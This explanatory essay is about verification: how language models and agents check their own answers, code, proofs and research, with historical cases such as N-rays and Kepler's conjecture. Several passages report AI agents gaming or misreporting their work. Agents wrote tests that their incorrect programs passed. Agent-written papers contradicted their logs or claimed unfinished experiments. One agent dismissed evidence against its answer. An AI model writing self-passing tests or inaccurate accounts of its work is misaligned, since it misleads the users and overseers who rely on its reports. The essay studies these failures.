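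Little is known about how far a trained checker's skill extends. Chen and colleagues found that it carried over to solutions written by a different model, but they tested only maths problems and only models with at most seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. GPT-4's trouble with the renamed version of Blocksworld shows that a model can check one form of a problem fairly well and another with the same logic very badly, although GPT-4 had no comparable training. Newer models still approve their own faulty work in some fields. For example, the coding agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K3 wrote tests that their incorrect programs passed.

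Labels for claims about the world are often expensive or don't exist yet. A company can pay mathematicians to mark proofs, but nobody can mark a forecast of next year's harvest until the harvest is in. A model might learn to check its reasoning, such as whether it multiplied the acreage correctly, but it can't learn next year's rainfall from training on past answers.

### Self-checks as a measure of confidence

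A self-check can be useful even if the model never changes its answer. For example, a developer might let a model answer only when it is confident and pass the other questions to a person. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tests how well a self-check works for this purpose by comparing it with confidence scores based on the probabilities the model computes when it first answers. These scores don't require running the model again.

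Phalod used two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge has hard science questions that require knowledge and reasoning, and TruthfulQA is designed to bring out common misconceptions. For each option, Phalod added up the log probabilities that the model gave to the option's words, then divided the total by the option's length to get an average score. The option with the highest average became the model's answer, and its share of the scores for all the options was the first measure of confidence. The second measure used the totals instead of the averages. For the self-check, Phalod showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded how much more probable "True" was than "False".

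The table shows how often each measure gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one, when one of each was picked at random. A useless measure would score 50%.

| Model | ARC: average score | ARC: self-check | ARC: total score | TruthfulQA: average score | TruthfulQA: self-check | TruthfulQA: total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 55.5% | 88.6% | 75.3% | 59.3% | 66.7% | 74.2% |
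| Qwen-1.5B | 55.7% | 76.5% | 69.3% | 61.1% | 54.8% | 63.4% |
| Phi-2 | 54.7% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 59.0% | 60.8% | 65.9% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 48.4% | 52.5% | 53.7% | 56.2% | 36.3% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 51.1% | 46.3% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 49.4% | 57.8% |

On the science questions, the self-check was much better than the average score for three of the five models, but the average score was close to useless there. On TruthfulQA, the total score did better than the self-check for every model. TinyLlama's self-check was misleading on those questions, because the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Qwen-1.5B's result depended on the wording, and rose from 54.8% to 62.0% when Phalod asked it to act as an auditor.

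The choice of confidence measure can make a large practical difference. Suppose a developer accepts an error rate of 10% and lets Qwen-7B answer only the questions it is most confident about. On ARC-Challenge, the model could answer 46% of the questions with the self-check, 33% with the total score and fewer than 1% with the average score. On TruthfulQA, it could answer 12% with the total score but fewer than 1% with the self-check. The comparison slightly favours the total score, because Phalod also used that score to choose the answers it was tested on, and some of its advantage may come from better answers.

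One explanation for the difference is that the two sets of questions bring out different kinds of error. A model may correct a slip in its reasoning about a science question when it checks its answer, but if it has absorbed a popular myth from its training data, the check will repeat the error. Phalod offers this only as a possible interpretation, because the two sets also differ in other ways. His models were also small and fairly old, and answers chosen from a few fixed options are easier to check than free text.

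Larger and newer models may check their own answers better, but size isn't the only factor. Qwen-7B judged its own answers much better than Qwen-1.5B did, while the DeepSeek model, which is slightly larger than Qwen-7B, was one of the worst. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares how well more recent models state facts with how well they verify them. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest of the GPT 5.4 models tested, verified facts no better than chance, while the larger versions did better. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed and only one was right, it was usually Gemini. But GPT 5.4 was right in a fair number of these cases, so even Gemini made mistakes that it could not have detected from its own verdicts.

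## Checking by running code and by formal proof

A programmer can check whether her program works by running it, and a mathematician can check a proof with a proof assistant such as Lean. In both cases the computer follows fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on what the author expected or hoped.

### What running a program adds

In an example from Luo and colleagues, an agent had to write a script that waits for a database to start. The script receives an address containing the server name, port number and database name, and the agent wrote its own code to split it. Before finishing, the agent tried the code on a complete address and got the message that there was no database called "db:5432", because the code had mistaken the server and port for the database name. The agent switched to an existing database library, and the script then worked.

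The agent might have found this mistake by rereading its code, but only if it had questioned that step. The error message appeared regardless, and it added new information because it came from the database software, not from the agent's assumptions about that software.

However, someone has to choose what to test, and a passed test covers only the inputs tried. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. A computer testing a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years to try them all.

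Programmers can still learn a lot from a sample if they draw it at random. A program that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a program that fails on more than 1.5% of inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 200 tests. The student programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had all passed 200 random tests, and none turned out to fail on more than 1.5% of inputs. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million tests.

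The calculation doesn't apply when the author picks the tests by hand, because she will pick cases she has thought of, and those are the cases her program is most likely to handle.

### Ten agents and their own tests

Luo and colleagues studied ten agents that picked their own tests. The agents attempted 89 tasks three times each and checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although they weren't told to in their basic instructions. Their checks caught 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the correct ones.

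A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, which by Bayes' rule raises a 30% chance of being right to about 50%. The actual results were close to this: on average, 32% of the first complete solutions were right, compared with 52% of those that passed.

The table shows six of the ten models. Its likelihood ratios follow from the published rates.

| Model | First solution right | Wrong solutions caught | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Right if passed | Right at the end |
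|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 3.1 | 30% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21% | 66% | 2.6 | 42% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 49% | 1.8 | 56% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45% | 54% | 2.0 | 63% | 79% |
| Opus-4.8 | 49% | 58% | 2.1 | 67% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 79% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest model, caught a larger share of its own wrong solutions than GPT-5.5 did. A solution that passed GPT-5.5's checks was still twice as likely to be right as one that passed Qwen3.5-9B's, but only because GPT-5.5 had more right solutions to begin with. The two models were checking different mistakes, so the higher catch rate doesn't mean Qwen3.5-9B is the better checker. GPT-5.5 may have fixed its obvious errors before completing a solution, leaving ones that were harder to catch.

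Although a pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct, the checking was well worth doing. Average accuracy rose from 32% to 57% between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Much of this gain came from failed checks, because a failed check shows that something is wrong and often where. The agents repaired about half of the wrong solutions they caught, ranging from 24% for Qwen3.5-9B to 76% for GLM-5.2. For GPT-5.5, these repairs account for roughly 19 points of a 29-point gain, so its later work must also have fixed some errors that the first round of checks missed.

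Some of these figures depend on three language models, which read each run and labelled when the solution was complete and how the first checks turned out. On 20 runs that people had reviewed, each model got the whole set of labels right between 77% and 87% of the time. The official grader, not a model, decided whether a solution was correct. The researchers also counted very light checks, such as listing a directory to see that a file exists, which may partly explain why so many wrong solutions passed the checks.

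Luo and colleagues then tried to teach three smaller models to check better. Each small model wrote a solution, and a stronger model, GLM-5.2, took over to test and repair it. The small models then trained on GLM-5.2's part of the successful runs. Their accuracy rose by 10 to 17 points, compared with 1 to 9 points when they trained on complete runs by GLM-5.2. Complete runs only show how to check GLM-5.2's solutions, which contain different mistakes from the small models' own.

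The official grader chose which runs to train on, but it is less clear that this choice needs an outside check. In *Governance Records as Supervision*, Salas (2026) had a model write plans for moving blocks and trained copies of it on 24 of them. A copy trained on plans selected by VAL, a program that checks plans against fixed rules, solved 102 of 160 new problems, while a copy trained on plans the model had selected itself solved 69. But when Salas repeated the training eight times with different random starting points, VAL's selection was clearly better twice, clearly worse once, and not clearly different the other five times.

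### When the test is wrong

A test can also reject a correct program. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problems reported in open-source software. An agent receives the report and the code, and succeeds if certain tests pass after its changes. The software's developers wrote those tests for their own solution, so passing can depend on details that aren't in the report, such as the exact wording of an error message.

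In 2024, OpenAI had 93 programmers examine 1,699 of these problems. They flagged 61% because the tests might reject a valid solution, and 38% because the description was too vague. OpenAI released 500 of the problems that passed this screening as SWE-bench Verified. It audited that set in 2026 and found that some of the tests still rejected correct solutions.

Suppose a test this strict passes 60% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 12, which raises an even chance of being correct to about 92%. A failure is weaker evidence, lowering an even chance only to about 30%. With the agents' own tests, a failure was stronger evidence than a pass.

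An agent that trusts a faulty test can make a correct program worse by changing it until the test passes. When a test fails, someone has to decide whether the program or the test is wrong, because the failure alone doesn't show which.

### Agents that write research papers

Running experiments leaves a record that a reader can compare with the author's account of them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for research papers written by AI agents. Ten scientists, most from American national laboratories, proposed 15 projects that followed up their own published or forthcoming work and needed only a computer. Each of nine agents attempted all 15 projects, with no time limit, and submitted a paper, code and logs for each one. When an agent stopped, the researchers could restart it up to five times to review and improve its work.

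The agents knew the conditions in advance. The paper had to be honest about what the agent had done, complete, and good enough to meet the scientist's own standard. None of the 135 papers met all three, and 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 of them the paper and the code didn't match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never completed. (A paper could have several of these faults.)

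| Model | Papers that passed the integrity check, out of 15 | Individual integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

A paper failed the check if it missed even one item. If 90% of the items had been enough, Astra would have passed on 13 papers and Sol and Opus 5.5 on nine each. The other six models would still have passed on none. A failure doesn't show that an agent meant to deceive anyone, because a paper can contradict its logs through carelessness.

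One of the runs shows how an agent can check its work by running a program and still miss a mistake. Claude Fable 5 planned to try four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its script for launching the experiments included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and this program took its list of experiments from the same script. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments had never run, and the agent relied on this result in its later reviews. If the program had taken its list from the original plan, it would have found the four missing experiments.

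Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs themselves. In 58, the agent had accepted a narrow check as proof that a broader task was complete, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

The grades in the table, however, came from a language model, GPT-6 Astra, which judged every paper four times. An item counted as passed if at least three of the four judgements agreed. Astra was also one of the nine models graded, and came first. To test the grading, Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to criticise papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without knowing which model had written them. Astra's grades agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal, and with about four in five of the weaknesses they raised as reviewers.

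This is good evidence that Astra can recognise a paper that falls short. But the scientists saw none of Astra's own papers, so their answers can't show whether it favoured itself. They also weren't asked to compare the papers with the logs, which was the purpose of the integrity check. The large differences between models are probably real, but a different judge needs to confirm Astra's lead over the others.

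### How a proof assistant works

Testing cannot establish that n + m equals m + n for all whole numbers, because there is always another pair to try. A proof covers every case, and a proof assistant can check it line by line.

One of Luo and colleagues' tasks was to complete a proof of this fact in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq. Part of the proof is to show that m = m + 0. Coq defines addition so that 0 + m is m, but m + 0 = m has to be proved. The agent used induction, which means proving a statement for 0 and then showing that if it holds for some number k, it also holds for k + 1. So the agent could assume that k = k + 0, and had to show that k + 1 = (k + 0) + 1.

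A person reading this would probably accept it at once, but Coq reported an error. The agent had told Coq to use the assumption by replacing k with k + 0, and Coq made the replacement on both sides. This gave (k + 0) + 1 on the left and (k + 0 + 0) + 1 on the right, which still didn't match. In its next attempt, the agent first applied the rule that two numbers are equal after adding 1 if they were equal before. That left k = k + 0 to prove, which was the assumption, and Coq accepted the proof.

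The agent's original file contained two gaps marked "admit", a command that lets an author put off part of a proof. Lean has a similar command called "sorry". Anyone who relies on a formal proof should therefore check that no such gaps remain.

A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs contain bugs. Its designers therefore have a small part of it, the kernel, check every proof the other parts produce. Those parts may search for proofs, suggest steps or fill in routine details. A bug in the search can stop the program from finding a proof, but it can't make the kernel accept a bad one. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines of code, so experts can read all of it.

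This is why it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. The kernel applies the same rules to a step that a language model guessed as to one that an expert wrote. A kernel can accept an invalid proof, but this is rare. Coq's kernel is much larger than HOL Light's, and a group that included some of Coq's developers reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug in it a year. Training that rewards a model for every proof the kernel accepts could also reward it for stumbling on such a bug. Users can reduce this risk by checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

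### Why mathematicians wanted one

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with important work by his student Samuel Ferguson. It was about 300 pages long and relied on extensive computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't verify all the calculations.

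The journal published the proof in 2005, but Hales wanted more than 99% certainty. He had already begun a project to write out the whole argument, including the calculations, in a form that proof assistants could check. He and his collaborators finished in 2014. They found errors in the original proof but were able to repair them all.

Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, turned to proof assistants because of mistakes in his own work, which he described in a 2014 essay. While lecturing on one of his early papers in 1999 and 2000, he discovered that the proof of a key step was wrong and that the step was false as stated. Several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their own work, and nobody had noticed the error. He proved a weaker version of the step that was good enough for his purposes.

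The other mistake took longer to settle. Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had published a theorem around 1990, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that it couldn't be true. Simpson hadn't identified a faulty step in their proof, so either side might have been wrong. Until 2013, Voevodsky remained sure that he and Kapranov were right. He concluded that mathematicians rarely check a difficult argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct. He spent much of his later career on new foundations for mathematics that would make it easier to write proofs in a form a computer could check, and he began to check his own work in Coq.

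A proof assistant would have helped Voevodsky in both cases because it checks every step, regardless of the author's reputation or the argument's resemblance to correct ones. He would have had to write out the missing step, and would have found that he couldn't.

### What the formal statement leaves open

A proof assistant checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. It can't tell whether that statement says what its author meant. The final theorem of Hales's project says that for every packing of balls with radius 1, there is a constant c such that for every r of at least 1,

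number of balls with centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

A person has to work out that this is Kepler's claim about piles of oranges, which isn't obvious. Dividing both sides by r³ turns the left side into the share of a large sphere that the balls fill, apart from small effects at its edge. The last term on the right becomes c/r, which shrinks toward zero as r grows, leaving π/√18, or about 74%. The person must also check that the formal definition of "packing" forbids overlapping balls, because otherwise the theorem would be about something else.

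Formal definitions can differ from ordinary ones in ways that are easy to overlook. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because negative numbers aren't available, and dividing by zero also gives 0. These choices are convenient and cause no contradictions, but they can make a statement that looks right mean something else. An author can also accidentally assume too much. A theorem about every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is true whatever its conclusion, since there are no such numbers, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

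Other automatic checkers have the same limit. Salas writes that a program such as VAL "defines correctness only within its declared contract", meaning the list of rules someone gave it. VAL can confirm that a plan follows the stated rules for moving blocks, but it can't detect that the list leaves out a rule that matters in practice.

Formalising a claim therefore still requires human judgement, but it leaves people far less to check. Someone relying on Hales's theorem can leave hundreds of pages of argument and many calculations to the computer, and concentrate on one statement and the definitions behind it.

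### OpenAI's mathematics papers

In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in mathematics and computer science, all written by its model Astra. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with Lean proofs of all ten, none containing "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI says that it helped to formalise the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness.

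The release of 6 October was much bigger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts, written by a model that OpenAI had not yet released, on 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof.

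OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one of them contained a sign error that invalidated a central argument. The other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a claim. A proof assistant would have rejected a step that relied on the wrong sign, so probably no one had fully formalised the withdrawn argument.

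Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's November account, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. The difference matters because an internal discovery would suggest that OpenAI can still find errors after publication without help. If outsiders found the error, that would suggest OpenAI's own checks had missed it.

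Nobody yet knows how many errors remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most worried about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

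Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading the proofs, some of which are very hard to follow. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes how a senior colleague tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the release, and it called at least one of the major results "a serious hallucination". That is another model's opinion and may be wrong, so a Lean proof of the result would be much stronger evidence.

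Even the manuscripts with Lean proofs need some human reading. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that independent mathematicians still have to assess the manuscripts' assumptions and significance. They don't need to follow every step of the argument, but they do have to compare the formal statement with the problem the manuscript claims to solve.

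## Checking against data, and the failure to use it

Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but to find out whether a river is rising, somebody has to look at the river. A farmer who thinks it is rising can push a stick into the bank at the water's edge and come back in an hour. If the water has dropped away from the stick, he was wrong.

### Predictions that can fail

An observation tests a claim only if it could have contradicted the claim, and people can often interpret a result to fit a claim after they have seen it. Fixing the prediction in advance makes this harder. Suppose a researcher tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of giving a positive result by luck. The chance that at least one is positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If she reports only a positive one, her readers see a result she would probably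 have got whether or not her claim was true. If she had named a single analysis beforehand, the chance of a positive result by luck would have been 5%.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found signs of this in a 2015 review of large American trials of heart disease treatments. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Other things had also changed, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

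*EvoBelief* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Each rival hypothesis has its prediction fixed before the test runs, so one measurement can support one hypothesis and count against another. All the readings from one experiment count as a single test, so an agent can't claim ten confirmations by reading one experiment ten ways.

The claimant must also be unable to adjust the result. A developer who keeps changing a program until it fits a set of examples can't use those examples to show that it works. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes learning this with recordings of the rock band Goose. He had AI agents build a detector for a kind of improvisation that leaves the composed song behind. He described it on a web page and showed it to two friends. It then failed on 44 recordings that hadn't been used to develop it, because it mistook changes within composed songs for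 improvisation. When he started again, he set some recordings aside for a final test and wrote a method in which he warned against cutting the music into fixed ninety-second sections. The first program the agents wrote used ninety-second sections anyway, and nothing in the process alerted him.

Even when a fixed prediction is tested on fresh data, the person reading the result can still misread it if they know what it ought to be. Blinding keeps that knowledge from the observer. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 medical trials with outcomes that called for judgement, in which some assessors knew which treatment each patient had received and others didn't. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average.

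### Blondlot's N-rays

In 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation and named it N-rays after the city. He detected the rays by eye. In a dark room, a faint spark or a dimly glowing strip seemed to brighten slightly when the rays fell on it. According to the historian Mary Jo Nye, at least forty people reported seeing such effects over the next three years.

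Many leading physicists outside France saw nothing. According to The Skeptic's *The Blondlot Bombshell*, some of them met at a British scientific conference in 1904 and decided that one of them should visit Nancy. They chose Robert Wood of Johns Hopkins University, an expert in optics who had also exposed fraudulent spiritualists.

Blondlot showed Wood an experiment in which Blondlot believed an aluminium prism spread N-rays into a spectrum. Blondlot located each part of the spectrum by moving a glowing strip sideways and noting where it brightened. Wood could see no change in the strip. According to APS's *September 1904*, Wood then secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to repeat the observations. Blondlot reported the same pattern, although nothing was left to bend the rays. Kook Science's *N ray* describes a second trick, in which Wood replaced a metal file that supposedly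 gave off N-rays with a piece of wood. The effect continued, even though Blondlot had found that wood didn't store the rays.

Blondlot reported the pattern whether or not the prism was there, so his reports had a likelihood ratio of 1, however precisely he measured the positions. Nothing suggests he was lying. He was straining to see tiny changes in a faint light, and he knew where they ought to be. He could not have run Wood's test alone, because he would have known whether he had removed the prism, but an assistant could have run it for him at any time.

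The experiment proved only that Blondlot's observations were no evidence for N-rays, although the American magazine Skeptic concludes that it proved the rays didn't exist. Many physicists had also tried his experiments without success, which was further evidence against the rays. The forty people who agreed with him added little support, since most of them were also looking for a faint brightening they expected to see.

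### When practice makes judgement reliable

Some people do learn to make good judgements they can't explain. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns, for example, sometimes recognise an infection before blood tests detect it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the skill of nurses and firefighters. In a joint paper in 2009, they asked when people should trust such intuitions and found that they largely agreed.

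Their first condition is that the situation is regular enough to learn, meaning that the signs a person can observe reliably indicate what happens next. Their second is that the person has had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A professional stock picker may have decades of practice, but share prices already reflect most of what he can find out, so there is little left for him to learn. Kahneman later illustrated the second condition with two kinds of doctor. An anaesthetist usually sees the effect of a decision within minutes, while a radiologist may never hear whether the shadow on a scan was a tumour.

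Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. Like the coding agent that rewrote its test, he had some control over the result used to check his judgment.

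Kahneman and Klein also agreed that a person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right. The share picker may feel as sure as the nurse, so an outsider has to judge their intuitions by what each has had the chance to learn.

Training met both conditions when it taught language models to check mathematics, where the rules never change and feedback is quick.

### Measuring and looking up

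Someone who reads a thermometer is measuring the temperature, while someone who reads yesterday's temperature in a newspaper is relying on testimony. The reporter must have had access to a thermometer, read it properly and copied the figure correctly. Testimony can still be an excellent check, and for most facts about the past it is the only one. But a document is only as reliable as its author's knowledge of the facts, and it can mislead by leaving things out even when every statement in it is true.

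A search can return a dozen pages that all go back to one source, and sometimes to the claim itself. In 2008 an American student edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to add that it was also known as the Brazilian aardvark, a name he had made up. Newspapers began to use the name, and Wikipedia's article later cited one of them as its source. Anyone who searched for the name after that would have found plenty of pages supporting it.

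A language model that searches the web may also find pages that another language model wrote. Since models tend to share errors, such a page can repeat the mistake the search should have caught. A model can reduce the risk by tracing a claim back to the original measurement, but many pages don't say where their claims came from.

Looking things up is still far better than answering from memory. Meiklejohn describes OpenScholar, a system that searches 45 million research papers, attaches passages from them to its claims and checks its answer against those passages. He argues that the sources supply "the possibility of contradiction", though they don't guarantee a true answer, since a model can misread a real paper. Before he counts a check as independent, he now asks what information it adds, what unwelcome result it could produce, and exactly which claim that result would rule out. A search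 for pages that agree with a claim is unlikely to produce an unwelcome result, because such pages exist for almost any claim.

### References to papers that don't exist

It is very easy to check whether a paper exists, yet authors at major conferences have failed to do so. ICLR (2026), a large machine-learning conference, reports in its account of that year's reviewing that many submissions cited documents that didn't exist or gave badly wrong details of real ones. The organisers attribute this to language models. A model can produce a convincing reference without having seen the paper because it has learned what authors' names, titles and dates usually look like.

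The organisers used a program that extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in several databases and on the web. It often flagged real papers, for example when an author had translated a foreign title into English, so the senior reviewers and then the programme chairs checked every flagged reference. At least three people examined each paper with a flagged reference. If they confirmed that a reference was invented, the conference rejected the paper without further review, but the authors could appeal.

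Even a small error rate would make this human work necessary. If the program wrongly flagged only one real reference in a hundred, about 40% of papers with 50 genuine references would get at least one false alarm. Failing to find a cited paper is good evidence that it doesn't exist, but it isn't enough to reject the work that cites it.

ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for breaking its rules, but doesn't say how many of those rejections were for invented references. In 2026, the organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found invented references in over 100 papers that reviewers had already accepted. The reviewers had presumably read the papers for their arguments and results and trusted the bibliographies. ACL first rejected the papers, then decided that their authors would have to resubmit them through the normal process.

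You can't tell from a broken reference whether a person or a model produced it, and people were inventing and miscopying references long before chatbots existed. But in a 2023 experiment that Meiklejohn cites, William Walters and Esther Wilder checked 636 references in short literature reviews by two older models, and could not find 55% of GPT-3.5's references or 18% of GPT-4's. An author who asked such a model whether its references were real would have been relying on the source of the error. They could have settled most cases in a minute by searching a library catalogue.

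### Which assumption failed?

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. To derive a prediction, a scientist also has to assume that the instruments work, that nothing else is interfering, and usually that several other theories are true. If H is the hypothesis, A stands for all these assumptions and O is the predicted observation, then

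H and A together imply O

When O fails to appear, logic shows only that H or A is false, not which one. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine went further, arguing that people can keep any statement, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. This is now known as the Duhem–Quine thesis.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was affecting Uranus, and calculated where that planet would have to be. Astronomers in Berlin looked there in 1846 and found Neptune within a degree of the spot. In 1859 he explained a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, with a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades and some reported seeing it, but it doesn't exist. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's theory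 of 1915 accounted for the orbit without an extra planet.

Le Verrier could not have worked out by logic alone which assumption to give up, but in both cases his choice led to a new prediction that astronomers could test by looking. The usual reply to Duhem and Quine is that people may protect a hypothesis by blaming something else, but they must then separately test whatever they blamed.

How much a failed prediction should count against a hypothesis also depends on how well people have already tested the assumptions. Suppose a researcher gives a hypothesis a 60% chance of being true and is 95% sure that her equipment works, and that the two are independent. If the hypothesis is true and the equipment works, the predicted result is certain. Otherwise, it has an even chance. When the prediction fails, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in the hypothesis to about 7%, but her confidence in the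 equipment only to about 88%. If she had been just 60% sure of the equipment, her confidence in the hypothesis would have fallen only to about 38%. Checking the equipment beforehand therefore makes it harder to blame the equipment for a failed prediction.

Some defenders of N-rays suggested that the critics' eyes weren't sensitive enough. A French journal, the *Revue scientifique*, proposed a fair test. It would give Blondlot two sealed boxes that looked the same, one containing steel, which should emit the rays, and the other lead, which shouldn't, and he would say which was which. Blondlot declined in 1906, saying the phenomena were too delicate for such an experiment. He may have believed this, but his refusal left his claim with no test that it could fail.

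### Agents that ignore their own results

The AI agents whose papers contradicted their own logs had access to the evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents use the results they collect. They gave agents running GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B tasks in eight areas of science. Some tasks had a set procedure, such as simulating how silicon melts. Others required the agents to work out the answer from evidence, such as identifying the metals dissolved in an unknown liquid by adding reagents and watching for colours.

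The researchers then analysed the reasoning in about 620 of the runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps of each run as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on, and marked which steps drew on which. The researchers counted evidence as ignored if no later step drew on it. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and stated a hypothesis they never tested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis because of evidence against it in 26%, and used several independent tests to check one hypothesis in only 7%.

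In one run, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its NMR spectrum, which shows how the hydrogen atoms in a molecule are arranged. Its hypothesis was an isopropyl ester, so it simulated that compound's spectrum. The simulation showed six hydrogen atoms at a position where the real spectrum showed three. The agent identified this mismatch and wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." Two messages later, it wrote that simulations can contain errors and gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer. Like Le Verrier, it attributed the mismatch to something other than its hypothesis, but it never checked whether the simulation was wrong.

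Some of the overall figures are less alarming than they sound. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, a run counted as ignoring evidence if the agent left even one result unused. An agent could act dozens of times in a run. The rate was highest, at 82%, in tasks with a set procedure, where an unused result may do no harm. It was 60% in the detective tasks, where evidence matters most. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which no contradictory evidence turned up, so agents didn't necessarily disregard contradictions in the other 74%.

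The differences between the models are uncertain because the paper gives conflicting figures. It reports in one place that Sonnet 4.5 revised a refuted belief in 41% of its runs, and in another that it did so in 4%. The labels look fairly sound. Three experts reviewed the labels for 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of them, although agreeing with an existing label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

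The models are also no longer new. Science News notes that agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have not yet been tested in this way, although GPT-OSS-120B does write out some reasoning. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) found something similar when they asked an agent using a newer model, GPT-5.5, to discover why certain compounds form one crystal structure rather than another. In three runs, the agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and never stated how a result had changed its beliefs. It may have changed them without saying so, but then nobody could check whether it had good reasons.

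Takahara and Mizoguchi then made the agent keep a register of its hypotheses, each with a probability that it could change only by attaching evidence. It could declare a hypothesis supported at 80% or more and refuted at 20% or less. With the register, the agent usually updated a probability right after recording evidence, and it refuted several of its own hypotheses. One textbook explanation started at 50% and fell to 14%.

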